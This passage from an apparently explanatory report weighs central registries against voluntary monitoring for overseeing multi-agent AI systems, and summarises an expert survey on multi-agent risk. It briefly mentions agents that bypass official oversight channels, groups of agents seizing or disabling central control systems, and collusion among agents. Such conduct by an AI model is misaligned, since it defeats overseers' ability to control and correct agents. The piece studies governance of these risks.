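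One requirement comes close to addressing the problems of dense environments, because products will have to minimise any harm they do to the availability of services that other devices and networks provide. Netgear's faulty routers would probably have breached it. But the reporting duty covers security problems, so it would probably not apply to the faulty agent in flat 12 or to thousands of agents crowding onto the same charger. The British and EU device laws regulate each manufacturer's products, and neither makes anyone responsible for watching how different manufacturers' products affect one another.

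### Central oversight or volunteers

Tomašev and colleagues make the fullest case for giving someone that responsibility. They propose a market that an agent could enter only after a central directory had linked its identity to a verified legal owner, even if another agent had created it. Several independent bodies would have the power to investigate and intervene. Before an important task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and could refuse those without adequate controls.

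Common rules would protect careful companies from being undercut. Safety checks cost money and slow an agent down, so without such rules, customers may prefer agents that skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that overseers may find it easier to regulate transactions they can see than to control what happens inside a model. This holds only while agents use the official channels, and OpenAI's agents did not.

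A central market also needs a boundary. Tomašev and colleagues want to separate it from the open internet and let information and money through only at controlled points. They acknowledge that the market's economic value comes from affecting the outside world, and that harm can get out through every connection. A purchasing agent that could order only from shops inside the market would be safer but less useful to its owner.

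Whoever ran the directory would have great power over everyone in it. The paper warns that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take control of the central systems and disable them or use them as weapons. The same danger exists on a small scale, since a landlord who can remove a dangerous agent from a building's registry can also remove the agent of a tenant who is behind on rent.

Even an honestly run registry could enable surveillance, because it would attach owners' names to logs that already reveal a household's habits. The issuer could reduce this danger by keeping the owner's name private and revealing it only after a report of harm. The garage would then know that somebody answered for the agent without knowing who. However, the issuer's records would still attract hackers and governments.

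Registration could also favour large companies. If certification cost $200,000 a year, it would add 20 cents per agent for a company with a million agents and $100 per agent for one with 2,000. Tomašev and colleagues recommend lighter disclosure duties for smaller companies. This would keep the market open to them but provide less information about their agents, and ten small suppliers with the same fault can cause as much trouble as one large one.

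The alternative is voluntary monitoring, in which companies adopt common standards and share what they observe without a central authority. It can start with whichever companies are willing, and nobody can take over the whole system by capturing one organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes methods for combining the companies' partial views as early-stage, with no settled institution to run them.

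Low participation weakens volunteer monitoring disproportionately. If companies with 40% of the agents take part and agents make contact at random, both sides are in the scheme in only 16% of interactions. At 80% participation, the figure is 64%. Those who stay out are also unlikely to be typical, since attackers have no reason to join and careless companies have little. Volunteers may still detect a widespread fault early, as in the example of the ten companies, but they cannot order an outsider to stop.

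Both approaches depend on standards, which can be dangerous to adopt too soon. Morabito and Tatipamula warn that early interfaces could become nearly impossible to change, and they worry especially about protocols that individual companies control. They cite QUIC, a method of sending internet data that worked well for Google, its developer, but needed years of standardisation and significant redesign before it became a general internet standard. An agent protocol already built into door locks and heating systems might not get a similar redesign.

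The Gradient Institute draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. It argues that identity systems, circuit breakers and cross-platform monitoring are easier to build while open environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add once large populations of agents depend on whatever was built first. The two positions conflict less if the early standards cover only a few things. Oversight needs a way to reach the responsible party and a way to stop the agent, so these are worth settling soon. Message formats and reputation scores can stay open to change for longer.

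### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts between September and November 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. One kind was multi-agent risk, which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. Of the experts, 109 said they had expertise in multi-agent risk.

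The experts did not rate multi-agent risk among the five most severe risks. Assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance that multi-agent risk causes a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10% on average. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

Even the bottom of that range is high, but it is weak evidence about household agents because the category covers all AI agents, including far more capable ones. Saeri and colleagues also caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The ratings are more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting them.

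For nearly all the risks, the experts held the developers of general-purpose models and public authorities most responsible for prevention. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The owner of flat 12, for example, cannot see the other agents' bookings or repair the software.

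There was less agreement about companies in between, such as those that provide computing power, cloud services or data. Whether they should be responsible depends on how much blame should fall on those who contribute indirectly to a harm. Saeri and colleagues, who use multi-agent risk as their example, consider this a question of values that more data would not settle. The answer matters a great deal in open environments, where a cloud provider may be the only company able to stop an agent whose owner nobody can find.
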